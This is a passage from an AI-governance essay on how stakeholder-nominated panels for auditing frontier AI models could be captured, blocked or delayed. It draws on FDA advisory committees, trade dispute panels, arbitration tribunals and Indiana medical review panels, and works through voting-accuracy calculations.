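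These connections don't show that any evaluation was wrong. Somebody who has worked at a developer may know where to look for problems. A shared outlook could also make evaluators stricter than the developer would like on catastrophic risks, while leading them to neglect other harms. Kalkar and colleagues are especially worried about that neglect. They point to a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk", and argue that focusing on such risks lets developers set the agenda. Two of them run an initiative for testing AI in everyday use, so they have their own interest in a broader agenda. Their point still applies to panels, because a developer has less need to influence the members if it can influence which question they must answer.

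Having each stakeholder group nominate its own evaluators does little to fix a shared blind spot, because nominees who all learned their testing methods at the same few organisations may miss the same flaw.

Conflict-of-interest rules address only part of the problem. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that frontier companies should not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make their payment depend on the findings. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) argues that the employment check in the forum's longer standard, AEF-1, misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. AEF-1 also can't remove an evaluator's fear of losing access to the next model after a harsh report, and it allows donors to have undisclosed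 stakes in AI companies.

Bak-Coleman goes too far in treating these gaps as proof that developers have captured the evaluations. But the gap over job offers is serious, because a developer could use a job offer to reward a panel member without paying them anything during the audit. A panel's rules could require members to disclose any discussion of future work with a stakeholder, and to leave the panel if they want to pursue it.

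Readers of current evaluations often can't check for such ties. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside evaluators. Twelve gave details of the evaluators' expertise, but only three described their background. On a scale from zero to two, the reports averaged 1.25 for explaining what the evaluators tested and 0.15 for explaining how the evaluators were selected and paid. All seven reports in the sample from METR, Apollo and government AI safety institutes scored zero on selection and pay, so the low average isn't due only to developers' own reports, which might have little selection to describe.

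Disclosure would help nominators avoid conflicts, but it would not add anyone to the pool. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving grants to new entrants and testing evaluators' proficiency, with some test cases hidden in their routine work. An appointing authority could adapt the tests by giving every candidate the same old transcripts, some containing known safety failures, and publishing how many failures each one caught. A hospital security specialist with no history in AI could then prove their competence. The affected parties would also learn which evaluators miss problems, something a developer might already know from experience.

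### Control of the testing equipment

New evaluators also need access to models and computing power. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authority over an evaluation's design from authority over its infrastructure, which includes computing power, data, funding and model access. The paper covers twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by an international network of government AI safety institutes.

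African researchers who controlled the design but not the infrastructure never had more than partial independence. Only two projects rated "high" for independence, and in both the researchers also controlled the infrastructure. One of the two used its institution's own hardware and rented computing, with no outside funding, so independence can be cheap for some kinds of evaluation. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the link between infrastructure and independence is partly true by definition, since they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence.

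One of the joint exercises illustrates the problem. In July 2025 Kenya's institute designed new tests of whether AI agents would help with fraud, phishing and impersonation. According to the published reports, a lead institute ran the tests, and the scoring used its tools. Automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The records don't show whether Kenya wanted to run the tests itself, or whether doing so would have prevented the scoring errors.

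The affected parties' nominee on an AI panel could end up in a similar position. The nominee might write excellent attack scenarios but have to rely on the developer's engineers to run them and its software to score the results. A budget for computing would help, but only the developer can provide access to an unreleased model. The law would therefore have to guarantee each nominee direct access that the developer couldn't withdraw during the audit.

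### Financial ties on drug advisory committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions about new drugs, and many of those experts have worked for drug companies. The FDA makes the final decision, but the votes are a large record of how technical experts with financial ties behave.

Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at meetings between 1997 and 2011. She compared members who had no ties to any affected company with members who had ties to the drug's sponsor, the company seeking approval. The results are odds ratios, so the last column below shows how often a member would vote for the sponsor if an otherwise similar member with no ties did so half the time.

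| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | Chance of voting for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 54% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 83% |

The result for members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors was not statistically significant. *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (The Milbank Quarterly, 2014) reports that members who received speaking or similar fees from both sides were less likely to vote for the sponsor than members with no ties. In a more recent presentation of the data, covered in AJMC's *ISPOR panelists ask can the FDA advisory committee process be strengthened*, the researcher put the overall effect of a tie to the sponsor at about ten percentage points.

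The contrast between exclusive and multiple ties is plausible, because a scientist who works for several rivals has less to lose by disappointing one of them. But judging by the published p-values, the difference between 1.49 and 1.16 could easily be due to chance. The advisory-board figure is also imprecise, and the true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6 to 15. The study also can't show that money changed anyone's vote, since companies may invite scientists who already like their drugs to join their boards. That matters less to a panel choosing whom to exclude, because the tie is a warning sign either way.

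Other researchers have reached different conclusions. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found a consistent but weak link between conflicts and votes for approval when they used the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. With a broader definition, conflicted members were significantly less likely to vote for approval. They also report that after Congress effectively excluded conflicted members, the committees' average expertise fell sharply and votes for approval rose. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (2026), a systematic review of 18 studies, calls the evidence on members' votes mixed.

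A reasonable rule for an AI panel would exclude people who advise only the developer under audit or have a stake in it, but allow past work for several developers if the member discloses it. An evaluator such as METR, which works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, would be less of a concern than one that worked for Anthropic alone. The comparison with drugs is imperfect, however, because a drug company may gain when the FDA rejects a rival's product, so ties to both companies create opposing incentives. AI developers are rivals too, but all of them might prefer lenient audits. An evaluator who depends on the whole industry for work may therefore be too lenient with every developer, even if it treats them equally.

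Who pays for the audit is a separate problem, and even the companies recognise it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic announced it would pay Accenture to evaluate it but also said pooled or government funding would be better.

### A captured regulator

The regulator's nominee is the most valuable member of a three-nominee panel to capture, because that nominee's vote decides the finding whenever the other two disagree. In the voting model from the previous section, each member who follows the evidence is right 80% of the time, and a half-loyal nominee votes for their own side half the time regardless of the evidence. The panel is right 82.4% of the time, whether the model is safe or unsafe, if the developer's and affected parties' nominees are half-loyal and the third member is neutral.

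Now suppose the regulator's nominee shares the developer's half-loyalty. If the model is unsafe, the developer's and the regulator's nominees each vote correctly 40% of the time, and the affected parties' nominee 90%. The panel reaches the right finding in three ways:

- All three are right in 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9, or 14.4%, of cases.
- The affected parties' nominee and exactly one of the others are right in 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.9, or 43.2%.
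- Only the developer's and the regulator's nominees are right in 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 1.6%.

The panel therefore recognises an unsafe model only 59.2% of the time. The same method gives the other results:

| Regulator's nominee | Panel recognises an unsafe model | Panel clears a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 82.4% | 82.4% |
| Half-loyal to the developer's side | 59.2% | 88.2% |
| Always votes to approve | 36% | 94% |
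| Half-loyal to the affected parties' side | 88.2% | 59.2% |

If safe and unsafe models are equally common and the regulator's nominee is half-loyal to the developer's side, the panel is right 73.7% of the time, which is worse than one neutral evaluator working alone. The affected parties can do little to correct this by choosing a more partisan nominee. Even one who always voted against release would raise the share of unsafe models the panel recognizes only from 59.2% to 64%.

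The last row matters because a government might order evaluators to pass a model or to fail it. It might want a national champion to succeed, or to punish a company that had criticised it. In the second case, the panel would block about two in five safe models.

There is no data on how a regulator's nominees would vote on an AI panel, but the FDA shows how a regulator can quietly tolerate conflicts of interest. It can issue a type of waiver that lets committee members take part despite ties that might make them appear partial. Kanter and Mankowitz note in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (2026) that the FDA does so at 27% of meetings and has never published these waivers. In March, Congress's audit office, GAO, concluded in *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) that the FDA should be more open about how it decides who has a conflict.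 An AI regulator should have to publish every waiver, with the reasons for it, before the panel begins work.

Kalkar and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to protect the body that approves IVOs from political shifts and funding restrictions, and that this body need not be part of government. Similar protections for a panel would include a fixed term and a guaranteed budget for the regulator's nominee, and a ban on officials contacting the nominee privately about a case. These protections would not help if the official choosing the nominee picked a loyalist.

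Replacing the regulator's nominee with a truly neutral chair would restore the 82.4%. But if a captured regulator also controlled the appointing authority, it could install a half-loyal chair, and the figure would fall back to 59.2%. The appointing authority therefore needs to be independent of both the regulator and the developer.

### Who nominates for the affected parties

The affected parties' seat is the hardest to fill because a general-purpose model's harms are spread across so many people. Suppose releasing the cyber model is worth $50 million to the developer but imposes an expected loss of $2 on each of 50 million people. The total loss is twice the developer's gain, yet nobody would spend an afternoon studying evaluators to save $2. Most of the people who will be harmed don't know it yet, and many will never have used the model. Hospitals are easier to organise, but a hospital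 group that gets a discount on the developer's products may not speak freely for patients.

By law, FDA committees include a consumer representative, and since 1991 the agency has also appointed a patient representative. Kanter and Mankowitz examined 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022 and found that at 38% of them, at least one of these representatives was active in an organisation that drug companies funded. At 11%, the organisation had received money from the sponsor of the drug under review. On the committee for nervous-system drugs, 89% of meetings included a consumer representative who was active in a company-funded organisation.

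These figures are probably underestimates, because the researchers counted an organisation as unfunded if they couldn't identify its donors. The representatives often didn't disclose their affiliations at meetings, and the public can't learn from the meeting who funds an organisation. The researchers did not test whether the ties influenced votes, and a patient group may want a drug approved for reasons that have nothing to do with its donors. But the study shows that a company can have financial ties to the people who are supposed to represent the public without paying any of them directly.

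Members of the public who speak at the meetings can have ties too. HealthDay's *Most speakers at FDA advisory committee meetings support drug approval* summarises a study by Leah Rand and colleagues of 1,481 testimonies from 2015 to 2023. Almost half of the speakers were patients or their relatives. PharmaVoice reports that 43% of the testimonies came from speakers who disclosed a conflict, often just payment for travel and lodging. In the systematic review, the odds of favourable testimony were three to six times as high for speakers with financial conflicts. This association is much stronger than the one for committee members, but it may arise because companies pay the travel costs of patients whom the drug has helped. An AI panel that heard from hospitals should ask who paid for them to attend.

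If a developer did win over the affected parties' nominator, the panel could miss most unsafe models. In the voting model, a panel with all three nominees half-loyal to the developer's side would recognise only 35.2% of them. Replacing the regulator's nominee with a neutral chair would raise that to only 54.4%.

Several kinds of nominator are possible. No AI regime uses stakeholder nomination, so comparing them relies mostly on reasoning from how similar bodies work elsewhere.

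| Nominator | Main advantage | Usual source of money | How a developer might gain influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unions | Permanent, with experience of nominating tribunal members | Members' dues | Offer concessions on jobs or training |
| Consumer bodies | Broad remit and some technical staff | Donations, grants or subscriptions | Donate, directly or through a foundation |
| Elected officials | Accountable to voters | Public salaries, campaign donations | Lobby, or donate to campaigns |
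| People drawn by lot | Hard to cultivate in advance | Public payment for their time | Influence the staff who brief them |

Unions would be good repeat players, and in Sweden they already propose members of the Labour Court. Dues also make them less dependent on donors. But they represent workers, whose interests can differ from those of other people at risk. A union negotiating with a developer over automation might be tempted to nominate a lenient evaluator in exchange for job guarantees.

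Consumer bodies represent more of the public, but they usually focus on customers, and someone whose hospital records are stolen may never have been a customer of the developer. The FDA evidence suggests that consumer bodies' finances need the most scrutiny. The nominee should declare their own income, but the nominating body should also publish its donors, and lose the right to nominate if it takes money from the developer under audit.

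An elected official has the best claim to speak for everyone, but may belong to the same party as the government that controls the regulator. Two of the three nominees could then take orders from the same party. Having a committee with equal numbers from government and opposition choose the nominee instead would reduce that risk, though its members might struggle to agree.

People drawn by lot, as jurors are, have no organisation for a developer to fund and no career in AI policy to protect. But like the brokers' customers, they would be choosing between experts they know nothing about. They would have to rely on briefings, so whoever wrote the briefings and the list of candidates would have a lot of influence.

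The most promising arrangement combines these nominators. Unions, consumer bodies and organisations at particular risk, such as hospitals, would each propose a candidate. The standing office would publish the candidates' records, financial ties and proficiency scores, and a group of residents drawn by lot would question the candidates and choose one. A compulsory fee on all developers could pay for the office, as long as no developer could reduce or withhold its share. A developer would then have to influence either several organisations at once or the office itself. The office would be the weak point, so its director should serve a single fixed term, and the unions and consumer bodies should be able to add their own material to the briefings.

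This arrangement would still leave out people in other countries. Criminals could use an American model to defraud people in Kenya, who have no vote in American elections and no chance of being drawn by lot there. The office could let foreign safety institutes propose one of the candidates, but residents of the developer's country would still make the final choice.

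## Can the panel be blocked or left without a majority?

A developer that can't win a panel's vote may be able to prevent the vote. It could refuse to nominate anyone or reject every candidate for chair, and its nominee could resign or obstruct the other members. The regulator and the affected parties could use the same tactics, and any party has a reason to do so if it prefers the default outcome to the finding it expects. Even a full panel may fail to reach a majority.

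### Refusing to fill a seat

A government accused of breaking a trade agreement usually gains from delay, because the measure in dispute stays in force until a panel rules against it. *Barriers to Panel Composition in RTA Dispute Settlement* (Falls, 2022) describes how governments have exploited this.

Chapter 20 of NAFTA let the United States, Canada and Mexico take disputes to a five-member panel. If a government failed to choose its panelists, they would be drawn by lot from a standing roster of up to 30 people. But all three governments had to agree on the roster and renew it every three years, and they let it lapse. A government could also reject, without giving a reason, any candidate who was not on the roster, so without a roster it could reject every candidate.

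In 2000 Mexico tried to form a panel on American limits on sugar imports. For 16 months the United States rebuffed its attempts to appoint panelists, and the panel never sat. Mexico retaliated with measures including a tax on soft drinks, and the United States successfully challenged them at the World Trade Organization (WTO). According to the Congressional Research Service's *USMCA* (2020), three Chapter 20 panels had convened since 1994, but none since 2000.

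Some agreements have no fallback if a party refuses to name a panelist. In March 2021 the European Union began arbitration against Algeria over trade restrictions and named its panelist. Their agreement gave Algeria two months to name a second panelist, but Algeria still had not done so by October 2022.

A party can also use the threat of blocking to limit what a panel examines. In the 1980s the United States delayed a panel on its trade measures against Nicaragua until the two sides agreed that the panel would not consider whether national security justified the measures. A developer might refuse to nominate anyone unless the panel ignored its internal monitoring. The law should therefore set the panel's question before anyone nominates a member.

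The USMCA, which replaced NAFTA in July 2020, has a roster that is harder to block. Each country names up to ten people, and if the three can't agree within 30 days, everyone named goes on the roster anyway. A country that names nobody gives up its own influence but doesn't stop the roster from being formed. The three governments completed the roster within days of the agreement taking effect. If the accused government in a dispute fails to choose its panelists, the complaining government may choose them all.

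An AI law could use the same principle. If the developer nominated no one within ten days, the appointing authority would fill the seat from a roster that did not need the developer's approval. The developer would lose its choice of evaluator but could not stop the audit. Copying the USMCA fully would be unwise, because the affected parties would then choose the developer's nominee and the panel would lose its balance.

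### A standing body that runs out of members

A standing body avoids the need to form a panel for each dispute, but somebody still has to replace members whose terms end. The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals against panel rulings, is meant to have seven members, three of whom sit on each case. Each appointment requires consensus among the WTO's member governments, so any one of them can block it.

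METI's *Developments Around the WTO Appellate Body*, from Japan's trade ministry, describes how Appellate Body members' terms ended one after another from June 2017 with no agreement to select successors. By December 2019 only one member remained, too few to hear an appeal, and that member left a year later. The United States has refused to let the selection begin, arguing that the body created rights and obligations that governments had not agreed to. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 the United States rejected a proposal from 132 WTO members to start filling the vacancies, the 102nd time the proposal had failed.

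A government that loses before a panel can appeal to the empty Appellate Body, which leaves the ruling unresolved. Governments had done this in 26 cases by the end of March 2025. In February 2026 the United States itself appealed a ruling on its Inflation Reduction Act tax credits, as Kanth (2026) reported in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*. Governments also bring fewer disputes. Requests for consultations, the first formal step, fell from 105 in 2015–2019 to 38 in 2020–2024, although the pandemic may explain part of the fall.

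In April 2020, the European Union and other members set up a substitute under which they agree to send appeals to arbitrators. It had 27 participants by March 2025, counting the EU as one, but the United States had not joined. A voluntary substitute helps only those who join it, and a party that wants to block rulings has little reason to join.

An AI panel with standing members would therefore need a rule for replacing them without unanimous consent. The USMCA has such a rule for its roster. Under the text published by Global Affairs Canada, a replacement joins after a month even if the countries have not agreed on that person.

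### Failing to agree on a chair

The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal had an appointing authority for this situation. The two governments created the tribunal in 1981 to settle claims arising from the Iranian revolution and the hostage crisis. Each government appointed three of the nine members, and those six were to choose the remaining three from other countries. Chambers of three, with one member from each group, heard most cases.

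In April 1984 the tribunal's president, Gunnar Lagergren, announced that he would leave in October. The six appointees held several rounds of talks but could not agree on a successor, according to President Reagan's report to Congress (Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, 1984). The United States then asked the appointing authority, the chief judge of the Dutch Supreme Court, to choose one. On 1 September he appointed Karl-Heinz Böckstiegel, a West German law professor, whom Lagergren made acting president later that month. The process took four months but ended before Lagergren left.

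The prospect of an outside appointment can also make a party cooperate. In a dispute over poultry, the EU says the Southern African Customs Union declined to name a panelist in November 2020. The EU asked the official acting as appointing authority to name one, and the customs union made its own choice three days later. When the two sides could not agree on a chair, the EU went back to the official, who drew a name by lot within about a week. The panel still did not formally begin until late November 2021, nearly nine months after the parties knew who its members would be.

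Falls thinks delay in such cases comes mainly from parties hesitating to use the fallback, perhaps because they are still negotiating. On an AI panel the fallback should therefore start automatically when a deadline passes. Otherwise hospitals might put off asking for it to avoid antagonising a developer whose software they use.

The authority must also be willing and able to act. The official in the poultry case held a post that alternates yearly between the two sides, so in another year someone from the side causing the delay could have held it. Several trade agreements name the WTO's director-general, but no director-general has appointed panelists under a regional agreement. Falls recommends the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, whose secretary-general has handled more than 800 requests since 1981. One large Asia-Pacific agreement names both, with the secretary-general as a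 backup. An AI law could also name two authorities and give each a week to act.

### A member who resigns or obstructs

Shafei Shafeiei, the Iranian member of one of the claims tribunal's chambers, was absent in July 1983, and the other two members issued awards without him. Shafeiei (1983) called their conduct illegal and accused them of "lies, hypocrisy and duplicity". In *Gould Marketing, Inc. v. Ministry of National Defense of Iran* (1983), the other two members added a statement about his missing signature.

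The most serious obstruction came on 3 September 1984, two days after Böckstiegel's appointment. Shafeiei and another Iranian member, Mahmoud Kashani, assaulted Nils Mangård, a Swedish judge and one of the neutral members, to try to exclude him from the tribunal. The tribunal suspended its proceedings on 5 September and postponed that autumn's hearings. It had resolved only 330 of 3,848 claims. A special chamber continued to approve settlements and withdrawals, but nobody could get a ruling on a contested claim.

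The United States formally asked for the removal of both men. Iran eventually replaced them, and the tribunal resumed work. A few years later, Richard Mosk, a former American member, wrote in *The Role of Party-Appointed Arbitrators in International Arbitration* (Mosk, 1988) that the tribunal was operating relatively successfully.

Resignation is a more common way to disrupt a case. *Resignation of Arbitrators* (Oloumi Yazdi, 2024) discusses the tribunal's remedy, the "Mosk Rule", which requires a member who resigns to finish any case in which they have taken part in a hearing on the merits. This prevents a resignation from forcing the others to start again, but only if the departing member turns up.

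Other rules deal with members who won't cooperate. At ICSID, if a party's appointee resigns without the tribunal's consent, the centre's chairman picks the replacement, so the party gains nothing by encouraging the resignation. Under the UNCITRAL rules, the appointing authority can, in exceptional circumstances, take away a party's right to name a replacement. Once the hearings have ended, it can instead let the remaining arbitrators finish the case.

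Lawyers call a tribunal that continues with a member missing "truncated". An AI panel should continue this way only as a last resort, because the two remaining members could split one to one. A nominee may also have a good reason to leave. If the affected parties' nominee resigned because the developer had cut off access to the model, and the other two carried on, the developer would have removed its strictest critic. The appointing authority should therefore find out why a member left before it lets the rest continue.

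It would be safer for each stakeholder to nominate an alternate at the start. The alternate would pass the same conflict-of-interest checks as the nominee, read the shared record of tests, and take over if the nominee left or repeatedly missed deadlines. This would cost more and tie up scarce evaluators, but an unprepared replacement could delay the finding by weeks.

### Votes without a majority

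Three members who all vote on a yes-or-no question can't tie. They can still fail to produce a majority if the question has more than two answers, as it does when a tribunal decides how much money to award. The main arbitration rules handle this differently:

| Rules | What happens without a majority |
|---|---|
| ICC | The president of the tribunal makes the award alone |
| ICSID | There is no award until a majority of all members agree, and an abstention counts as a vote against |
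| UNCITRAL | There is no award, though the presiding arbitrator may decide procedural questions alone |

Suppose the investor's nominee wants to award $90 million, the state's nominee $10 million and the president $50 million. Under the ICC rule, the president can award $50 million without persuading anyone. Each nominee can at best move the president a little, so holding out for an extreme figure is pointless. The drawback is that a president with poor judgement doesn't need anyone's agreement either.

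Under the other two sets of rules, the president needs the agreement of one of the nominees. If both are willing to deal, the president can press each for concessions by threatening to side with the other, and the award will probably stay near $50 million. But if the state would pay nothing without an award, its nominee may reject every figure. The president can then form a majority only with the other nominee, and the result depends on which of them is more anxious to finish.

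Something similar happened at the claims tribunal in the case of Starrett Housing, an American company that had been building apartments near Tehran. The president of the chamber was ready to find that Iran had expropriated the project, but Kashani dissented. The American member, Howard Holtzmann, thought the decision dated the expropriation months too late and gave an accounting expert "needlessly muddled" instructions. His *Concurring Opinion of Howard M. Holtzmann* (1983) explains that he joined it "with reluctance" because otherwise there would be no majority and the case, already more than ten months past its hearing, could be delayed indefinitely. Holtzmann had to accept the president's terms because delay hurt the American company, but it didn't hurt Iran, so Kashani could dissent freely.

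A president can also form a majority with a different nominee on each issue, perhaps joining one on whether the state is liable and the other on how much it owes. Mosk objected to these "multiple majorities" because they often gave the president decisive power. A majority rule may therefore restrain a president less than it appears to.

An AI panel would face the same problem if it could attach conditions to a release. In the cyber example, suppose the developer's nominee wants the model released to everyone, the affected parties' nominee wants it withheld, and the chair would release it only to vetted security firms. If the model can go on sale without a finding, the affected parties' nominee has to accept the chair's restrictions or get none. If it can't, the developer's nominee has to accept them or get no release.

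The panel can avoid the bargaining by voting on two yes-or-no questions, in an order fixed beforehand. It would first ask whether vetted firms may use the model, and the developer's nominee and the chair would vote yes. It would then ask whether the public may use it, and the chair and the affected parties' nominee would vote no. This works when each option is stricter than the last, but less well when the members want different kinds of conditions, such as better monitoring or a lower limit on use.

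A panel of four can tie even on a yes-or-no question. If all four members follow the evidence, with the same 80% accuracy as in the earlier voting model, they split two to two in 6 × 0.8² × 0.2² of cases, or 15.4%. At least three of them are wrong in another 2.7%. If the chair has no casting vote, the default outcome settles every tie:

| Panel of four | Ties | Unsafe models released if the default is release | Unsafe models released if the default is to wait |
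|---|---|---|---|
| All members follow the evidence | 15.4% | 18.1% | 2.7% |
| Developer's and affected parties' nominees always vote for their own side | 32% | 36% | 4% |

Waiting has a corresponding drawback, because the honest panel would hold back 18.1% of safe models instead of 2.7%. The default works like a fifth vote that always goes the same way, so whoever writes it into law has as much influence over a divided panel as a chair with a casting vote.

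### Fitting an audit between model releases

Leading AI laboratories release new models about every two months, and arbitration is too slow to keep up. The UNCITRAL rules allow 30 days for nominations and another 30 for choosing a chair, which would use up those two months. If there is still no chair, the appointing authority normally sends the parties a list of candidates, and they have 15 days to return it. The panel could therefore take about 75 days to form, and the model's successor might be on sale before testing began.

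Shorter deadlines help only if the parties meet them. Falls gives these times for forming trade panels:

| Dispute | Time allowed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-border trucking (NAFTA) | 30 days | Almost 17 months |
| Poultry (EU and southern Africa) | 25 days | Nearly 20 months |
| Labour rights (EU and South Korea) and wood exports (EU and Ukraine) | 10–15 days | 6–7 months |
| Solar products (USMCA) | 35 days | 46 days |
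| Dairy (USMCA) | 35 days | 41 days |
| Car parts and origin rules (USMCA) | 40 days | 75 days |

The USMCA panels formed much faster than the others, which suggests that panels form faster when the complaining party controls the fallback. Three cases are too few to be sure, and even the fastest would have taken up most of a two-month release cycle. A roster does not guarantee speed, since the EU disputes in the table had rosters too.

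The best solution is to form the panel before there is a model to audit. Each developer could have a standing panel for a year, with its chair and alternates already appointed and cleared to see confidential material. At the current pace, it would examine about six models. Panel members would spend more time with the developer's staff, which could make the members more sympathetic to the developer, so they should not serve consecutive terms.

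The developer would have to tell the panel about a planned release well in advance and provide a near-final version. The panel could then do most of its testing early and check only what had changed in the final version. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version the evaluators examined, so the panel would still have to make that final check. They also cite reports that developers have demanded very short turnaround times. The regulator should therefore set the minimum testing period, with extra time if the developer provides access late.

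A periodic audit avoids the deadline problem, but a developer may release new models before the next report. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would report at least every six months, and a developer could release about three models in that time. Such reports may be frequent enough to check whether a company follows its safety procedures, but they would come too late to decide whether a particular model should be released.

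### Who gains from delay

Suppose the cyber model would earn the developer $1 million a day. If it can be released without a finding, a developer that delays the panel for 60 days earns $60 million before the panel can rule against it. By then, the developer may be ready to replace the model and start the process again. If release has to wait for a finding, the same delay costs the developer $60 million. Opponents of the release get what they want without showing that the safeguards are inadequate, and a rival company gets two months without competition from the model.

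AI laws and bills already differ on what happens without a decision. Sen. Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, so a model without a decision would have to wait. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, but they are not a condition for releasing a model, so a late audit would not block a release. If a legislature added a panel to either scheme without changing the default, that default would determine who had a reason to obstruct the panel.

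One remedy is to make the default depend on who caused the delay. If the developer refused access or missed a deadline, the model would stay off the market, which is fair because the developer could end the delay at any time. If the regulator or the affected parties missed a deadline, the appointing authority would fill their seat and the audit would continue. A slow nominating office should not be enough to let the model go on sale, since the people at risk had no control over the delay. However, the authority would have to decide within days who was at fault, and each side would try to blame the other.

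A limited release would give both sides less to gain from delay. Vetted security firms could use the model to find and fix flaws in their clients' software, but the public could not use it until the panel reached a finding. The developer would earn some money but would still want a finding that let it sell more widely. Hospitals would face less risk than under a full release, though perhaps not much less if one of the vetted firms had poor security. This default would suit a cyber model better than one whose main danger was escaping the developer's control, because releasing that model to even a few customers could be too risky.

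The limited release would also need an end date, or opponents who were satisfied with it could stall indefinitely. If the restrictions expired after 60 days, the developer could stall instead. The rules could require the regulator to make the decision itself at that point and publish its reasons, but a regulator that wanted a particular result could then get it by letting its own nominee hold up the panel.

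## Does evidence from arbitration apply to technical audits?

Most of the evidence about nominees comes from arbitration, but arbitrators do a different job from AI evaluators. Some differences suggest that a loyal nominee would do more damage in an audit than in arbitration, and others suggest less.

### How audits differ from arbitrations

In an arbitration, the parties supply the documents and witnesses, and the tribunal weighs a record that everyone can see. An auditor has to find the evidence. Charnock and colleagues list places where an evaluator inside a developer might look, including monitoring systems, training environments, logs of what AI agents did and interviews with staff. This makes a loyal nominee more dangerous on an audit panel. When an arbitrator misjudges a document, the other two can object because they have read it too, but if the developer's nominee talks the panel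 out of a revealing test, the other members never see a result. A sceptical nominee is also more useful in an audit, because they may look somewhere nobody else would have. The experiments on affiliation did not measure either effect, since the researchers chose what the participants read.

Gaps in the evidence also matter more in technical audits. Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid finding, so that a developer can't pass an audit by withholding information. A panel would then have three possible answers and might not reach a majority for any of them. It would be simpler to ask whether the developer has shown that its safeguards are adequate. A member who thinks the evidence is insufficient would vote no and explain what was missing.

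An arbitration usually settles a past dispute permanently, whereas an audit finding may be out of date as soon as the developer changes the model. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, which would make one biased finding matter less because later tests might expose it. However, evaluators would also have more time to become loyal to the developer.

Arbitrations usually have two sides that want opposite things, but alliances in an audit can shift with the question. In the cyber example, hospitals fear criminals who might use the model, but they would also benefit if a security firm used it to find flaws in their software. They might support the developer on a limited release and oppose it on a public one. Counting dissents by the "losing side's" nominee would therefore be much less informative than in arbitration. The arbitration data also don't show how often two stakeholders'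 nominees would vote together against a third.

Some audit questions have answers that others can check, such as whether the model produced working attack code in a particular test. No test can settle whether a risk to hospitals is acceptable. Puig and Strezhnev's survey concerned a discretionary question, so it is a better guide to how nominees would make that second kind of judgement. The arbitration evidence is therefore most relevant to the final judgement about risk and least relevant to the search for evidence. Experts can still be biased on factual questions, though, as the forensic experts' scores showed.

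### Clinicians, appraisers and engineers

Several bodies that do technical work have members chosen by the parties. A patient who wants to sue a doctor for malpractice in Indiana generally has to take the claim to a medical review panel first. Under the Indiana Code (2011), each side chooses one health care provider, and those two choose a third. A lawyer chairs the panel but has no vote, according to ACEP's *Exemplary statutory language for pre trial screening panels*, which reproduces such a statute. Louisiana's panels have the same basic structure.

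The chair's role in Indiana differs from the chair's role in arbitration. The lawyer runs the procedure, but the third clinician has the deciding vote. An AI panel could split the job in the same way, so that the person who sets the agenda can't also decide the result.

Indiana also makes it hard to block a panel. Once the parties have a chair, each side has fifteen days to choose a member, and the chair fills the seat if a side misses the deadline (Indiana Code, *Selection periods; notification; selections by chairman*). Nearly every licensed provider in the state must be available to serve, which gives the parties a far larger pool than AI evaluation has. Ramsey points out in *DTCI*, a column for Indiana defence lawyers, that in practice the parties often agree on some other way of choosing members.

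All three voting members must be health care providers, so a patient can look for a strict doctor but can't nominate someone from outside the profession. The affected parties would have a similarly limited choice if everyone qualified to audit a frontier model had trained or worked in the same few organisations.

Either side can use the panel's opinion as evidence in court, but it does not bind the court. According to the Indiana Department of Insurance's *Medical Review Panel*, the panel should finish within 180 days of the last member's selection. Each clinician receives up to $500 plus travel expenses, and the side that wins the majority opinion pays the panel's costs. Delay is a common complaint about such panels, and in 2018 Kentucky's Supreme Court struck down a similar scheme because it delayed patients' access to the courts.

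A study of the nominees should compare each panel member's vote with the side that chose them. How often panels find for the patient would reveal little about the nominees, because if most opinions favour doctors, the panels may be lenient or many of the claims may be weak. Indiana's panel members have to sign a written opinion, so researchers with enough opinions and selection records could make this comparison.

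Insurance appraisal deals with a narrower question. Many American property policies let either side demand an appraisal when they disagree about the size of a loss, such as the cost of repairing a roof. Courts generally decide whether the policy covers the damage. The insurer and the policyholder each choose an appraiser, and the two appraisers choose an umpire, or a court does if they can't agree. Any two of the three can set the amount. The appraisers usually inspect the damage themselves, which makes them more like auditors than arbitrators.

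American courts disagree about how impartial the appraisers must be, so evidence from one state may not apply in another. The outcomes are also hard to study because an award is typically a private document that lists amounts without reasons. Even a large collection of awards would show only how far each appraiser's figure was from the final one, which could be wrong.

Construction dispute boards are the closest of the three to a standing audit panel. On a typical three-member board, the owner and the contractor each propose an experienced engineer or lawyer, whom the other must accept. The two parties then agree on a chair or let the first two members choose one. The board forms when work begins and visits the site regularly, so its members already know the project when a dispute arises. Mutual approval should keep out the most partisan candidates, though either side can also use it to delay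 forming the board.

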